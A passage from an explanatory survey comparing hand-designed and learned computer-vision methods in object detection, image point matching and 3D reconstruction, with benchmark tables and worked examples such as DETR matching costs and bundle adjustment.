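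Wan and colleagues found that the parts still added 3.4 points when everything was trained together, so they were not entirely redundant. But this system scored well below the 54.2% that R-CNN reached with its fully connected layers, and most later detectors developed from R-CNN.

### Learned proposals and hand-set anchors

R-CNN took 13 seconds per image on a GPU to propose regions and compute their features, partly because it ran the network separately on each region. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) describes a version that runs the convolutional layers once per image and takes every region's features from the same map. With the VGG16 network, it was 213 times faster than R-CNN, at 0.3 seconds per image. The 0.3 seconds excludes the time spent proposing regions, which a separate program still did and which was now the bottleneck.

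In *Faster R-CNN*, Ren, He and colleagues replaced selective search with a small network that works on the same feature map as the detector. At each position, the network considers nine anchor boxes, in three sizes and three shapes. (These are unrelated to the anchors of a part model.) For each box, it estimates whether an object is there and how to adjust the box to fit. Mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007 rose from 66.9% with selective search to 69.9% with the learned proposals.

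Training had replaced a hand-designed procedure, but the new method still depended on numbers set by hand. Ren and colleagues chose the sizes and shapes of the anchors, and how much an anchor had to overlap an object to count as a correct example in training. Using only one anchor per position lowered the result by 3 to 4 points.

Like its predecessors, Faster R-CNN needed non-maximum suppression, the standard method for removing duplicate boxes. The method keeps the highest-scoring box, discards any that overlap it too much, and repeats the process with those that remain. It may discard a correct box when two real objects overlap heavily, such as two people hugging. Wan and colleagues had kept the method but included its effects in the training loss, which raised their HOG part model from 30.7% to 33.2%.

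### DETR

Carion, Massa and colleagues removed both the anchors and the suppression step in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). Their detector, DETR, computes a feature map with a convolutional network and passes it to a transformer. Transformers use attention, in which each element of a set collects information from the others, with weights that depend on the elements' content. DETR has 100 output slots, far more than the seven or so objects in a typical test image. Each slot gives either a class and a box or "no object".

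DETR avoids duplicates because of the way it is trained. For each training image, a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm pairs every real object with a different slot, at the lowest total cost. The cost of a pair is

−(probability given to the correct class) + (box error).

Suppose an image contains one dog and two slots each predict a box around it. The first gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and has a box error of 0.2, so its matching cost is −0.7. The second has a probability of 0.8 and an error of 0.3, for a cost of −0.5. The algorithm pairs the dog with the first slot, which has the lower cost, and training pushes the second towards "no object", although its box was nearly as good.

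To check whether the network had learned to remove duplicates itself, Carion and colleagues applied ordinary suppression after each of the transformer's six decoder layers. Suppression helped after the first layer, when the slots had not yet been able to exchange information. The benefit shrank with each layer, and after the last few, suppression slightly worsened the results by removing correct boxes.

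"End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers" compared DETR with an improved Faster R-CNN on COCO, which has 118,000 training images. COCO averages precision over several overlap thresholds, so its scores are lower than PASCAL VOC's.

| Average precision on COCO | All objects | Small objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Faster R-CNN | 42.0% | 26.6% | 53.4% |
| DETR | 42.0% | 20.5% | 61.1% |

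Removing two designed steps therefore left the overall score unchanged but made training slower. DETR went through the training images 500 times, compared with about 109 for Faster R-CNN.

DETR still had plenty of designed structure. Carion and colleagues chose the number of slots, the matching rule and the weights of the different errors. They also used a fixed formula to encode each feature's position in the image for the transformer. In shorter training runs, average precision was 40.6% with the formula, 39.6% with learned position codes and 32.8% with no position information. Training could therefore replace the formula with little loss of precision, but the network still needed position information.

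### Anchors and suppression return in new forms

Later researchers brought back some of the discarded ideas. *Integrating Affordances and Attention models for Short-Term Object Interaction Anticipation* (2026) attributes DETR's slow training to unstable matching, attention over the whole image, and the lack of built-in assumptions such as anchor boxes. *DINO* (2022) describes one successor, Deformable DETR, which predicts anchor points and restricts attention to a few places around a reference point. DINO builds on a detector whose slots start from anchor boxes, which the network adjusts layer by layer. These boxes are more flexible than the nine fixed boxes of Faster R-CNN.

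DINO reached 49.9% on COCO after only 12 passes through the training images, using the same convolutional network as DETR, a ResNet-50. The anchors were one of several changes, so the result can't be attributed to them alone.

Duplicate suppression came back too. *MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lists three DETR variants that use the old procedure explicitly, and it introduces a trainable substitute. The design starts from a weakness in DETR's attention, which treats the slots as an unordered set. Two identical slots therefore always receive identical outputs, so the network cannot keep one and reject the other.

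MDS-DETR breaks the tie by sorting the slots by confidence and letting each one attend only to those ranked above it. The model learns to drop a slot's prediction when a higher-ranked slot has a better box for the same object. If there is no better box, the slot can attend to an extra token instead, which leaves its prediction largely unchanged. The earlier layers can then train with several slots per object, which gives them more correct examples. With 300 slots, a ResNet-50 and 12 passes through the training data, MDS-DETR scored 49.8%, compared with 47.0% for an improved Deformable DETR and 49.5% for the best earlier variant in the comparison.

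Suppression still runs from high confidence to low, as in the hand-written rule, but training now determines how strongly one box suppresses another. The attention step has no hand-crafted settings, which is how Lee and colleagues describe their suppressor as a whole, but their training procedure still has a maximum number of slots per object, a minimum match score, and a weight that balances class against box position.

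Detectors from 2025 and 2026 still rely on many such choices. People decide how many slots there are, how the layers connect, which predictions count as correct during training, and how to weigh different kinds of error. They also design the encoder, the part of the transformer that processes the image features. *Le-DETR* (2026) revises the encoder to make real-time detection more efficient. *RT-DETRv4* (2025) improves a real-time detector with the help of large pre-trained vision models, so its designers must also choose which model it learns from.

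## Matching points between photographs: SIFT against learned descriptors

Point matching requires much more precision than object detection. If a dog is 100 pixels wide, PASCAL VOC accepts a box of the right size that is 20 pixels too far to one side. A matching program takes a physical point in one photograph, such as the corner of a particular window, and has to find the same point in another, ideally to within a pixel. Later steps use the matches to calculate how the camera moved, and a match that is 20 pixels off is useless for that calculation.

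A descriptor for matching also has to separate things that a classifier should treat alike. Similar features for all windows help a classifier name them, but matching requires different descriptors for neighbouring windows on the same wall, and nearly the same descriptor for each window in sun and in shade. AlexNet's success at naming objects therefore did not guarantee that learned features would replace SIFT for matching, the job Lowe had designed it for.

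### Features from an object classifier

In *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox had low expectations when they compared SIFT with features from a network with AlexNet's architecture, trained on ImageNet. They also trained a smaller network without object labels. They cut 16,000 patches from Flickr photographs and made 150 altered copies of each by moving, turning, resizing, recolouring and blurring it. The network learned to tell which patch a copy came from.

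All the methods described the same image regions, so the test compared only the descriptors. Most of the data came from 16 photographs that Fischer and colleagues rotated, zoomed, warped, relit and blurred by known amounts, which gave 400 pairs of images. The program matched regions with similar descriptors, and a match was correct if the matched region overlapped the true one by at least 60%.

Both networks had clearly higher average precision than SIFT for every change except blur, and they led SIFT by about as much as SIFT led raw pixels. On strongly blurred images, the ImageNet network did worse than SIFT, while the network trained on blurred copies did slightly better. The latter also did better than the ImageNet network overall, so good matching features did not require training with object names. Results on an older set of 48 real photographs were similar but less clear.

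SIFT took about 3 milliseconds per patch on an ordinary processor, while the networks took 11 and 38. The test also didn't measure how precisely a method locates a point. A square region 50 pixels wide could be 12 pixels to one side of the true region and still pass the 60% limit.

### Three tasks on the same patches

Over the next few years, researchers trained networks specifically to match patches, but published comparisons often disagreed. On the same dataset, one paper ranked SIFT below ORB and another ranked SIFT above it. ORB is a fast hand-designed method that describes a patch with 256 yes-or-no comparisons between pixels. Balntas, Lenc and colleagues (2017), in *HPatches*, blamed settings that papers often did not report, such as the size of the patch around each point. In one series of photographs, increasing the patch from 4 to 12 times the size of the detected point raised SIFT's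 score on the hardest pair from 0.11 to 0.35.

HPatches removes this freedom by giving every method the same patches. It has 116 scenes with six photographs each. About half the scenes vary in lighting and half in viewpoint. Balntas and colleagues cut patches from one photograph and used the known geometry to cut the corresponding patches from the other five. They also shifted, stretched and rotated the patches to imitate the errors of a real detector, with rotations of up to 30 degrees in the hardest version.

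The benchmark has three tasks. In verification, the program decides whether two patches show the same point. In matching, it searches all the patches of another photograph for the right one. In retrieval, it searches for five correct patches among 20,000 distractors.

Learned descriptors led in verification, but in matching and retrieval a version of SIFT came second to DeepDesc, a convolutional network. This version started from RootSIFT, which divides the descriptor's numbers by their sum and takes the square root of each. For example, 81, 18 and 1 become 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, whose square roots are 0.90, 0.42 and 0.10. The largest number is now nine times the smallest instead of 81 times, so a few strong gradients no longer dominate the comparison.

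Balntas and colleagues then whitened the descriptor, which removes correlations between its numbers, and normalised it again. Whitening needs no labels, but it uses statistics from a sample of patches, so the runner-up was not purely hand-designed. They processed the learned descriptors in the same way, and most of those improved too.

Verification results were a poor guide to performance on matching and retrieval. A descriptor consisting of only two numbers, the average and the spread of a patch's brightness, did well at verification but failed completely at the other two tasks. The likely reason is that those tasks involve many wrong candidates for each right one. In a photograph with 1,300 patches, a method that accepts only 1% of non-matching pairs still leaves about 13 false candidates beside the right one. In most papers at the time, learned descriptors were trained and tested on a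 collection of patches from just three scenes, using a task much like verification.

### From patches to camera positions

Schonberger, Hardmeier and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Evaluation of Hand-Crafted and Learned Local Features*, tested descriptors inside a complete 3D reconstruction system. They argue that matching scores are an incomplete measure, because extra correct matches between similar photographs don't necessarily help with photographs taken from very different viewpoints or in different light. So they also measured how many photographs the system could place, and how accurate and complete the reconstructions were. Few of their scenes had known camera positions, so much of the evaluation relied on indirect measures, such as the number of image points in a reconstruction.

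In *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines* (2020), Jin, Mishkin and colleagues obtained camera positions for almost 30,000 tourist photographs of 25 landmarks. They used SIFT to reconstruct each landmark from all its photographs, usually hundreds or thousands, and treated the resulting positions as correct. They then tested how well each method recovered those positions from only two photographs, or from sets of 5, 10 or 25. Using SIFT for the reconstructions might have favoured SIFT in the test, but when they repeated one reconstruction with a learned descriptor, the camera angles changed by a median of only 0.05 degrees.

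The score is an average over pairs of photographs, based on the error in the estimated camera angles. A pair with no error counts as 1, a pair with an error of 3 degrees counts as about 0.7, and a pair with an error above 10 degrees counts as 0.

In the two-photograph test, the program first pairs each descriptor with its nearest neighbour in the other photograph. It keeps only pairs that are nearest neighbours in both directions and, for most methods, also pass Lowe's ratio test. Many of the remaining matches are wrong, so the program then runs RANSAC (random sample consensus), which picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera geometry that fits them, and counts how many other matches also fit that geometry. RANSAC repeats this thousands of times and keeps the geometry that fits the most matches.

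Jin and colleagues tuned the ratio test and RANSAC separately for each kind of feature. The table gives some of their results on nine landmarks they had not used for tuning, with the best of three RANSAC versions for each method.

| Points and descriptor | Two photographs, 8,000 points | 5 to 25 photographs, 8,000 points | Two photographs, 2,000 points | 5 to 25 photographs, 2,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
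| ORB | 0.167 | 0.351 | 0.082 | 0.191 |
| SIFT | 0.458 | 0.626 | 0.288 | 0.456 |
| RootSIFT | 0.494 | 0.677 | 0.315 | 0.500 |
| SIFT's points, HardNet descriptor | 0.554 | 0.710 | 0.403 | 0.566 |
| SIFT's points, SOSNet descriptor | 0.559 | 0.702 | 0.409 | 0.578 |
| Key.Net's points, SOSNet descriptor | 0.502 | 0.704 | 0.413 | 0.634 |
| R2D2 (learned points and descriptor) | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.361 | 0.615 |
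| SuperPoint (learned points and descriptor) | – | – | 0.296 | 0.546 |

HardNet and SOSNet are convolutional networks that describe patches around the points SIFT finds. HardNet's training compares each patch with its true match and with the most similar wrong patch in the batch, using the loss

max(0, 1 + distance to the true match − distance to the nearest wrong patch).

If the distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the wrong patch further away. This resembles Lowe's ratio test, which also checks whether the best match is clearly closer than the next one.

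With 8,000 points, SIFT was competitive: the best learned descriptor scored 13% higher than RootSIFT on pairs of photographs and 5% higher on larger sets. With 2,000 points, the best learned methods led by 31% and 27%, probably because each point matters more when there are fewer. ORB, which is also hand-designed, did badly throughout, so hand design was no advantage in itself.

### Why the lead shrank

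On the older collection of patches, papers had reported improvements of up to 39-fold over SIFT. A common measure is the share of non-matching pairs that a method accepts when it accepts 95% of the matching ones. If this share falls from 20% to 0.5%, the improvement is 40-fold, but a complete system gains much less, because the ratio test and RANSAC would have removed many of those false matches anyway.

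RANSAC can hide differences between descriptors. Seven matches are enough to calculate the geometry of two photographs, so if a share w of the matches is correct, a random sample of seven is entirely correct with probability w⁷. On the landmarks used for tuning, RANSAC accepted 34.4% of SIFT's matches and 40.0% of HardNet's. If the accepted matches were the correct ones, a sample would be nearly three times as likely to be entirely correct with HardNet. But a 99.9999% chance of drawing at least one such sample would require about 24,000 samples with SIFT and 8,400 with HardNet, and Jin and colleagues allowed 250,000. RANSAC would therefore almost certainly find a good starting point with either descriptor. HardNet's extra matches can still make the estimated geometry more accurate, but that is a smaller benefit than succeeding where SIFT fails.

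Poor settings had also made SIFT look worse than it was. With the recommended settings for RANSAC in OpenCV, a widely used vision library, SIFT scored 29% lower on the tuning landmarks than with tuned settings. That difference is larger than the gap between RootSIFT and the best learned descriptor. RootSIFT's square root, which needs no training, closed about a third of the gap between SIFT and SOSNet on two photographs with 8,000 points.

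The learned detectors had a different weakness. Key.Net, a network that only finds points, was best at finding the same points again to within three pixels. Yet with 8,000 points and two photographs, SOSNet scored 0.502 on Key.Net's points and 0.559 on SIFT's. A detector can find a point again within three pixels without locating it exactly. D2-Net, a 2019 network that had led other benchmarks, scored only 0.251. Jin and colleagues suggest that its points were imprecise because it finds them on feature maps smaller than the image. On a map a quarter of the image's width, for example, neighbouring positions are four image pixels apart.

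Learned detectors did better on larger sets of photographs. On these sets, Key.Net's points were about as good as SIFT's with 8,000 points, and clearly better with 2,000. Jin and colleagues attribute this to bundle adjustment, which corrects small errors in position when many photographs show the same point.

### Learning the matching step

Nearest-neighbour matching handles each point almost independently, which makes repeated patterns difficult. If a wall has two identical windows, their corners have nearly the same descriptor, and the ratio test rejects both. A person would use the rest of the picture and notice that one window is above the door.

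Jin and colleagues also tested a network trained to examine the coordinates of all the proposed matches together and discard those that don't fit the others, before the usual geometric calculation. It discarded about 80% of SIFT's matches. On sets of 5 to 25 photographs, this raised SIFT's score from 0.626 to 0.682, about two-thirds of the way to HardNet's 0.710, without changing the points or descriptors. On two photographs, the gain was only about 4%.

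Without retraining, the filter lowered HardNet's score on two photographs by 7%, perhaps because the filter had learned from SIFT's matches. A learned part of a pipeline can thus depend on the parts it was trained with, so a designer can't always replace one part without retraining another.

SuperPoint (DeTone, Malisiewicz and Rabinovich, 2018) is a single network that learns both to find points and to describe them. It trains first on drawings of simple shapes, whose corners are known exactly, and then on real photographs warped in known ways. In Jin and colleagues' test with 2,000 points, SuperPoint scored slightly lower than RootSIFT on pairs of photographs and somewhat higher on larger sets. Learning both the points and the descriptors therefore gave no consistent advantage with ordinary matching.

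SuperGlue (Sarlin et al., 2020) replaces the nearest-neighbour search with a neural network that takes the positions and descriptors of all the points in both photographs. The network uses attention to update each point's descriptor with information from other points in either photograph, so a window corner's descriptor can come to include information about the door below it. It then scores every possible pair and optimizes the assignment over all points together.

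For example, suppose points A and B in one photograph have these scores with points X and Y in the other.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Nearest-neighbour matching sends both A and B to X, and the check in both directions then keeps only A–X. The best one-to-one assignment is A–Y and B–X, which totals 1.65, against 1.10 for A–X and B–Y. SuperGlue solves a softer version of this problem, in which a point can remain unmatched. LightGlue, from 2023, follows the same principle but saves time by stopping early on easy pairs of photographs. *Deep learning reforms image matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such methods as merging the search for matches with the removal of bad ones.

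LoFTR (2021) also removes the detector. It compares features on a coarse grid across both photographs, then refines the position of each match. It can therefore find matches on a plain wall, where a detector might find no points. Dense matchers such as RoMa estimate a match and its certainty for every pixel.

SIFT computes the points and descriptors for each photograph once and reuses them in every comparison, so 1,000 photographs require 1,000 computations. LoFTR and similar methods process two photographs together, so they must repeat much more of their work for each pair, and 1,000 photographs form 499,500 possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the positions these methods find depend on which two photographs they compare. The same corner may have slightly different positions in different pairs, which makes it hard to follow through a large collection.

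### Where SIFT still competes in 2026

This problem has renewed interest in detectors. Shenoi, Lindenberger and colleagues (2026), in *RaCo*, write that deep learning has greatly improved descriptors, but has improved detectors less. They call SIFT still "highly competitive", especially when photographs are rotated or points have to be located exactly. One reason detectors have improved less is that nobody can tell a network which places on a building are the correct ones to detect, whereas a program can calculate which two image points show the same place.

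RaCo is a small network trained on pairs of crops from the same photograph and rewarded for finding the same point in both. Shenoi and colleagues compared it with SIFT and other detectors, matching the points by the known geometry instead of by descriptors. On HPatches, SIFT's average position error was 0.99 pixels, against 0.98 for RaCo and 1.19 for SuperPoint. But SIFT found only 44.0% of the points again within three pixels, while RaCo found 58.5%. On ETH3D, a collection of photographs of real 3D scenes, SIFT had the largest error of the six detectors, at 1.62 pixels.

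Rotation tests gave the clearest evidence for designed structure. Shenoi and colleagues rotated 20 photographs through a full circle in 10-degree steps and measured how often each detector found the same points again to within one pixel.

| Detector | Points found again, averaged over all angles |
|---|---|
| DISK (learned) | 7.3% |
| SuperPoint (learned) | 25.3% |
| DaD (learned) | 27.1% |
| SIFT | 52.3% |
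| RaCo trained without added rotations | 13.8% |
| RaCo | 71.5% |
| RaCo with rotation built into its filters | 74.8% |

SIFT's detector copes with rotation because its blur treats all directions alike. RaCo handled rotation better by training on crops turned to every angle. Building rotation into the network's convolutions improved the result a little but made the network almost nine times slower. Designed structure was therefore the better choice for handling rotation only until someone trained a detector on rotated images.

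Fonod and Geroliminis (2026), in *Consensus Capture in Reference-Based UAV Video Stabilization*, compare complete systems for aligning every frame of a hovering drone's video with a single reference frame, so that researchers can measure traffic movement. They report that hand-designed features remain the default in working systems of this kind.

The first part of the benchmark used 4K aerial photographs that had been warped by known amounts and degraded with noise, haze and blur. Each system had to undo the warp. All the systems worked at full resolution, and all except LoFTR used up to 8,000 points.

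| System | Kind of features | Median error (pixels) | Time per frame (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKAZE | Hand-designed | 0.075 | 0.53 |
| RootSIFT | Hand-designed | 0.082 | 0.39 |
| SIFT | Hand-designed | 0.084 | 0.31 |
| BRISK | Hand-designed | 0.094 | 0.50 |
| DISK with LightGlue | Learned | 0.128 | 0.36 |
| ORB | Hand-designed | 0.141 | 0.10 |
| DeDoDe with LightGlue | Learned | 0.178 | 0.84 |
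| XFeat | Learned | 0.254 | 0.11 |
| Key.Net with LightGlue | Learned | 0.396 | 1.32 |
| LoFTR | Learned | Ran out of memory | – |

The four leaders were too close to rank. Many users would not notice the difference, because even the largest error corresponds to only about 2 centimetres on the ground. Tuning mattered much less than in Jin and colleagues' tests, because Fonod and Geroliminis used a newer version of RANSAC that does not depend on one fixed error limit.

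On real video, SIFT, RootSIFT and AKAZE again scored best. These scores are less independent because the reference solution also used SIFT. When Fonod and Geroliminis checked the results against points they had marked by hand, they could not distinguish the systems by their typical errors.

Real traffic caused a different kind of error. When many cars move off together, their matches agree with one another, and RANSAC may fit the motion of the cars instead of the road. In the fast version of the test, ORB made this error or failed completely in 28 of the 304 frame pairs with such a group. BRISK did so in 6 pairs, SIFT and RootSIFT in 2 each, and the learned systems in none. Hiding the vehicles from the detector prevented these errors for every system.

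Fonod and Geroliminis give three reasons why hand-designed features remain the default. They need no training data, they run without a GPU or other accelerator, and they make no assumptions about the kind of image. The last claim is slightly too strong, because SIFT assumes that useful points look like blobs and that gradients describe them well. But these assumptions don't come from a training set, whereas a network trained on tourist photographs may have learned from few or no aerial views. Several of the learned systems also failed when the image was rotated by more than 30 degrees.

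However, a hovering drone is an easy case for matching because its view changes by only a few pixels from frame to frame. The benchmark also covers only the options in one software library, which leaves out SuperPoint and the dense matchers. Zhang and colleagues report that the classical pipeline often fails when the light or viewpoint changes a lot, or when surfaces have little texture. They still call the pipeline practical and effective, and note that industry widely uses ORB because it is efficient.

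## 3D reconstruction: geometric equations against one trained network

A hundred overlapping photographs of a church are enough to work out both the shape of the church and where the photographer stood for each picture. Researchers call this problem structure from motion. Until recently, programs solved it by taking matching points, found by SIFT or a learned method, and applying equations that people had derived from the geometry of cameras.

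Since 2024, single networks have estimated camera parameters and 3D points directly from pixels. They are much faster than the older programs and work on some photographs where those programs fail. On ordinary sets of well-overlapping photographs, the networks are still less accurate.

### How COLMAP places the cameras

COLMAP, which Schönberger and Frahm describe in *Structure From Motion Revisited* (2016), is the standard program for the geometric approach. According to its documentation, it works in three stages: finding features, matching and checking them, and reconstructing the cameras and the scene. It normally uses SIFT to find features, then matches them by comparing descriptors from different photographs.

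The check uses the fundamental matrix, which confines the match for a point to a single line in the other photograph, called the epipolar line. This is the first camera's line of sight to the point, as the second camera sees it. If two identical cameras stand side by side at the same height and face the same way, the epipolar line is the pixel row at the same height, and a match on any other row is wrong. For cameras in general positions, the condition is

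x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0,

where x₁ and x₂ are the matched points, written as (column, row, 1), and F is the fundamental matrix, a grid of 3 by 3 numbers that depends only on the cameras. For the two cameras side by side, the condition reduces to row₁ − row₂ = 0. COLMAP uses RANSAC to find the F that fits the most matches, then discards the others.

Some wrong matches pass this test. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (Chui, Andrade-Loarca and Cremers, 2026) points out that in a row of identical windows, the corner of the wrong window can lie on the right line.

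COLMAP then starts the reconstruction with two photographs. It calculates how the cameras were positioned relative to each other and triangulates the matched points, which means finding where the two lines of sight meet. Then it adds photographs one at a time. A new photograph usually shows some points whose 3D positions the program has already calculated. The program uses three of them to narrow the new camera's position to a few possibilities, and the others to choose between these. It then triangulates the newly visible points, removes those that fit badly, and corrects the whole reconstruction by bundle adjustment before small errors build up.

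Recent versions of COLMAP also offer the learned feature ALIKED and the matcher LightGlue. SIFT is still the standard choice, according to *Global Structure-from-Motion Meets Feedforward Reconstruction* (Pan, Schönberger and Pollefeys, 2026).

### The equation behind bundle adjustment

Let xᵢⱼ be the place where photograph i shows point j, Cᵢ the camera's position, direction and focal length, and Xⱼ the point's position in space. Bundle adjustment looks for the cameras and points that minimise

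E = Σ ‖xᵢⱼ − π(Cᵢ, Xⱼ)‖²,

where the sum covers every point in every photograph that shows it. The function π calculates where the camera should see the point. It expresses the point in the camera's own coordinates, as X to the side, Y up or down and Z ahead, and applies the pinhole formula to get (f · X/Z, f · Y/Z). The distance between the predicted and the observed place is the reprojection error.

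Suppose three cameras stand in a row, facing the same way, and f is 1,000 pixels. The program estimates that they stand at 0, 1 and 2 metres. It also estimates that point A is 2 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead of the first camera, and that point B is 5 metres straight ahead of it.

| | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Camera 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A, predicted | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Point A, observed | 200 | 100 | 20 |
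| Point B, predicted | 0 | −200 | −400 |
| Point B, observed | 0 | −200 | −360 |

The errors are 20 and 40 pixels, so E = 400 + 1,600 = 2,000. Moving camera 3 to 1.8 metres changes its predictions to 1,000 × 0.2/10 = 20 and 1,000 × (−1.8)/5 = −360. E then falls to zero. Moving the points instead would make them fit the first two cameras less well. With real photographs, no arrangement fits perfectly, so the program adjusts thousands of points and all the cameras together to make E as small as it can.

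Because light travels in straight lines, the pinhole formula, X/Z, holds for any scene, including one that nobody has photographed before. The design of HOG includes a guess that the directions of edges in small cells are a good way to tell people from backgrounds. Training could improve on that guess, but not on the formula for a pinhole camera.

The formula requires a still scene and mostly correct matches. Real lenses bend straight lines slightly, so COLMAP adds terms for lens distortion. Squaring the errors gives a few very wrong matches too much influence, so programs often replace the square with a function that grows more slowly for large errors. Choosing that function involves a guess about measurement errors, but requires no assumptions about what the photographs show.

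Bundle adjustment also needs a good starting point, because it improves the estimate in small steps and can get stuck. It needs matches as well. According to Pan and colleagues, classical programs tend to fail when surfaces have little texture, photographs barely overlap, cameras turn without moving much, or buildings have several sides that look alike.

### DUSt3R and VGGT

DUSt3R (2024) is a transformer that takes two photographs and predicts a 3D position for every pixel in both, using the first camera's coordinate system. It doesn't need the camera positions or lens properties as input, and these can be calculated afterwards from the predicted points. For more than two photographs, DUSt3R works on pairs, and a separate optimisation shifts, rotates and rescales the results so that they line up. Its successor, MASt3R, also produces features for matching.

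*VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer with about 1.2 billion weights that processes anything from one photograph to hundreds at once, instead of working in pairs. The network cuts each photograph into patches and adds a camera token, a list of numbers in which it collects information about the camera. Its attention layers alternate between combining patches within one photograph and combining them across all the photographs. From each camera token, the network computes nine numbers: four for rotation, three for position and two for the field of view. From the patches, it computes the depth and 3D position of every pixel, and features for tracking points across photographs.

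Training compared all these outputs with correct answers from 17 collections of scenes and took nine days on 64 GPUs. The correct answers came from depth sensors, computer-generated scenes and structure from motion, so VGGT learned partly from the results of the equations it was meant to replace.

Wang and colleagues wanted to build in as little 3D knowledge as possible, but they still made the first camera the origin, chose which quantities the network would predict, and alternated its attention layers between single photographs and the whole set. On ETH3D, the collection of real scenes that Shenoi and colleagues also used, the average error of the 3D points was 0.71 with alternating attention and 0.83 when every layer covered all the photographs.

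VGGT can predict 3D points directly, or it can predict depths and cameras and then compute the points with the hand-written pinhole formula. Using the formula gave a slightly lower error, 0.68 compared with 0.71, even though the network had been trained to output the points itself.

### VGGT on tourist photographs

Wang and colleagues tested VGGT on the Image Matching Challenge, which uses the kind of tourist photographs that Jin and colleagues had collected. As in Jin and colleagues' test, the score is an average over pairs of photographs. Each pair has two angular errors, one in the estimated rotation between the cameras and one in the estimated direction from one camera to the other. The test doesn't measure the distance between cameras because photographs alone don't determine the scale of a scene.

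Pan and colleagues define a pair's error as the larger of these two angles. AUC@3 is the area under a curve showing the share of pairs with an error below each limit from 0 to 3 degrees. In effect, each pair scores 1 − error/3, or 0 if its error is above 3 degrees, and AUC@3 is the average score multiplied by 100. For example, three pairs with errors of 0.6, 2.4 and 9 degrees score 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so AUC@3 is 33. With a limit of 10 degrees, they score 0.94, 0.76 and 0.10, so AUC@10 is 60. Wang and colleagues combine the two angles slightly differently, but their scores mean much the same.

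| Method | AUC@3 | AUC@10 | Time per scene (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP with SIFT | 23.58 | 44.79 | Over 10 |
| VGGSfM v2 (a trained pipeline that includes bundle adjustment) | 59.32 | 76.82 | About 10 |
| VGGT | 39.23 | 71.26 | 0.2 |
| VGGT with bundle adjustment | 66.37 | 84.91 | 1.8 |

Bundle adjustment raised AUC@3 by 69% but AUC@10 by only 19%. VGGT alone placed most cameras roughly correctly, and bundle adjustment mainly reduced errors of a few degrees. The refinement was also fast, because VGGT's own 3D points gave it a good starting point. Wang and colleagues also tried including bundle adjustment in training. Small early experiments were promising, but each training step took about four times as long, so they left it out.

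The comparison with COLMAP is less reliable, because published scores for classical programs vary widely. On CO3Dv2, a collection of photographs of single objects, Wang and colleagues report an AUC@30 of 25.3 for COLMAP with learned features and matching. Pan and colleagues report 42.1 for GLOMAP, a faster relative of COLMAP, with SIFT. Chui and colleagues report 74.9 for COLMAP with SIFT. All three evaluations used ten photographs per scene. VGGT's score varies much less, from 88.2 in its own paper to 85.1 in the tests by Chui and colleagues. The evaluations may differ in how they handle photographs that a classical program fails to place. The program's settings also matter, as they did in the tests of SIFT.

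### Photographs from a drone

Surveyors usually photograph an area from the air with an overlap of 60–80% between neighbouring pictures. *An Evaluation of DUSt3R/MASt3R/VGGT 3D Reconstruction on Photogrammetric Aerial Blocks* (Wu, Landgraf and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the new networks could reconstruct scenes from such photographs. The researchers used pictures of three areas, taken from a height of about 80 metres, and compared the reconstructions with laser scans. They ran all the methods on subsets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 38 photographs, but only VGGT and COLMAP could handle the largest subset, which had 191.

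The error in these tests is the average vertical distance between the reconstructed points and the scanned surface. Completeness is the share of scanned points that lie within a vertical distance of one metre from the reconstruction.

COLMAP can't produce a model from a single photograph, because triangulation needs two lines of sight. The networks still produced a plausible model of the streets and buildings, with holes around some buildings and small towers missing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) attribute such results in *Review of Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction* to regularities learned from training data, such as the tendency of surfaces to be flat. With two photographs, COLMAP produced a model of only one area, with an error of 2.3 metres, while VGGT's errors were between 0.4 and 1.0 metres. With five, COLMAP's errors were 7 to 13 centimetres, about a fifth of VGGT's, although COLMAP's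 models were slightly less complete.

The table gives averages over the three areas, with COLMAP using the full-size photographs.

| Photographs | VGGT error (metres) | COLMAP error (metres) | VGGT completeness | COLMAP completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38, overlap about 10% | 3.19 | 0.55 | 46% | 12% |
| 38, overlap about 70% | 0.66 | 0.10 | 30% | 27% |
| 191, normal overlap | 3.97 | 0.40 | 40% | 61% |

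Wu and colleagues report that the networks had an advantage in completeness of up to 50%. That figure is a difference in percentage points from one area at 10% overlap, where VGGT reached 58.6% and COLMAP 8.1%. VGGT's error there was larger, at 1.6 metres against COLMAP's 0.9. At normal overlap, the two were about equally complete with 38 photographs, and COLMAP was far more accurate.

The networks could not use the photographs at full resolution. VGGT accepts images up to 518 pixels wide, and DUSt3R and MASt3R accept 512. If a photograph is 5,180 pixels wide, each pixel VGGT receives covers 10 by 10 original pixels. To test the effect, Wu and colleagues also gave COLMAP photographs reduced to 512 pixels. In the main test with 38 photographs, COLMAP's error on two of the areas was still about 0.3 metres, against 1.1 to 1.2 for VGGT. On the third area, COLMAP's error rose to 4.2 metres, and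 VGGT did much better. Low resolution therefore explains only part of VGGT's disadvantage.

More photographs made VGGT less reliable. With 191 photographs, it placed cameras 10 to 42 metres from their true positions on average, and its model of one area showed the same buildings in several places. COLMAP's average camera error stayed below 0.8 metres, but it could not place 4–6% of the photographs. It also split that area into three models. VGGT took under two minutes and COLMAP took 88. Wu and colleagues recommend COLMAP for normal surveys and VGGT as a supplement when photographs are sparse.

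### Geometry inside the networks

Nobody gave VGGT the equation for epipolar lines, but it might have learned something equivalent, or only what rooms and streets usually look like. In *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked for the equation inside DUSt3R, VGGT and Depth Anything 3, a later network of the same kind.

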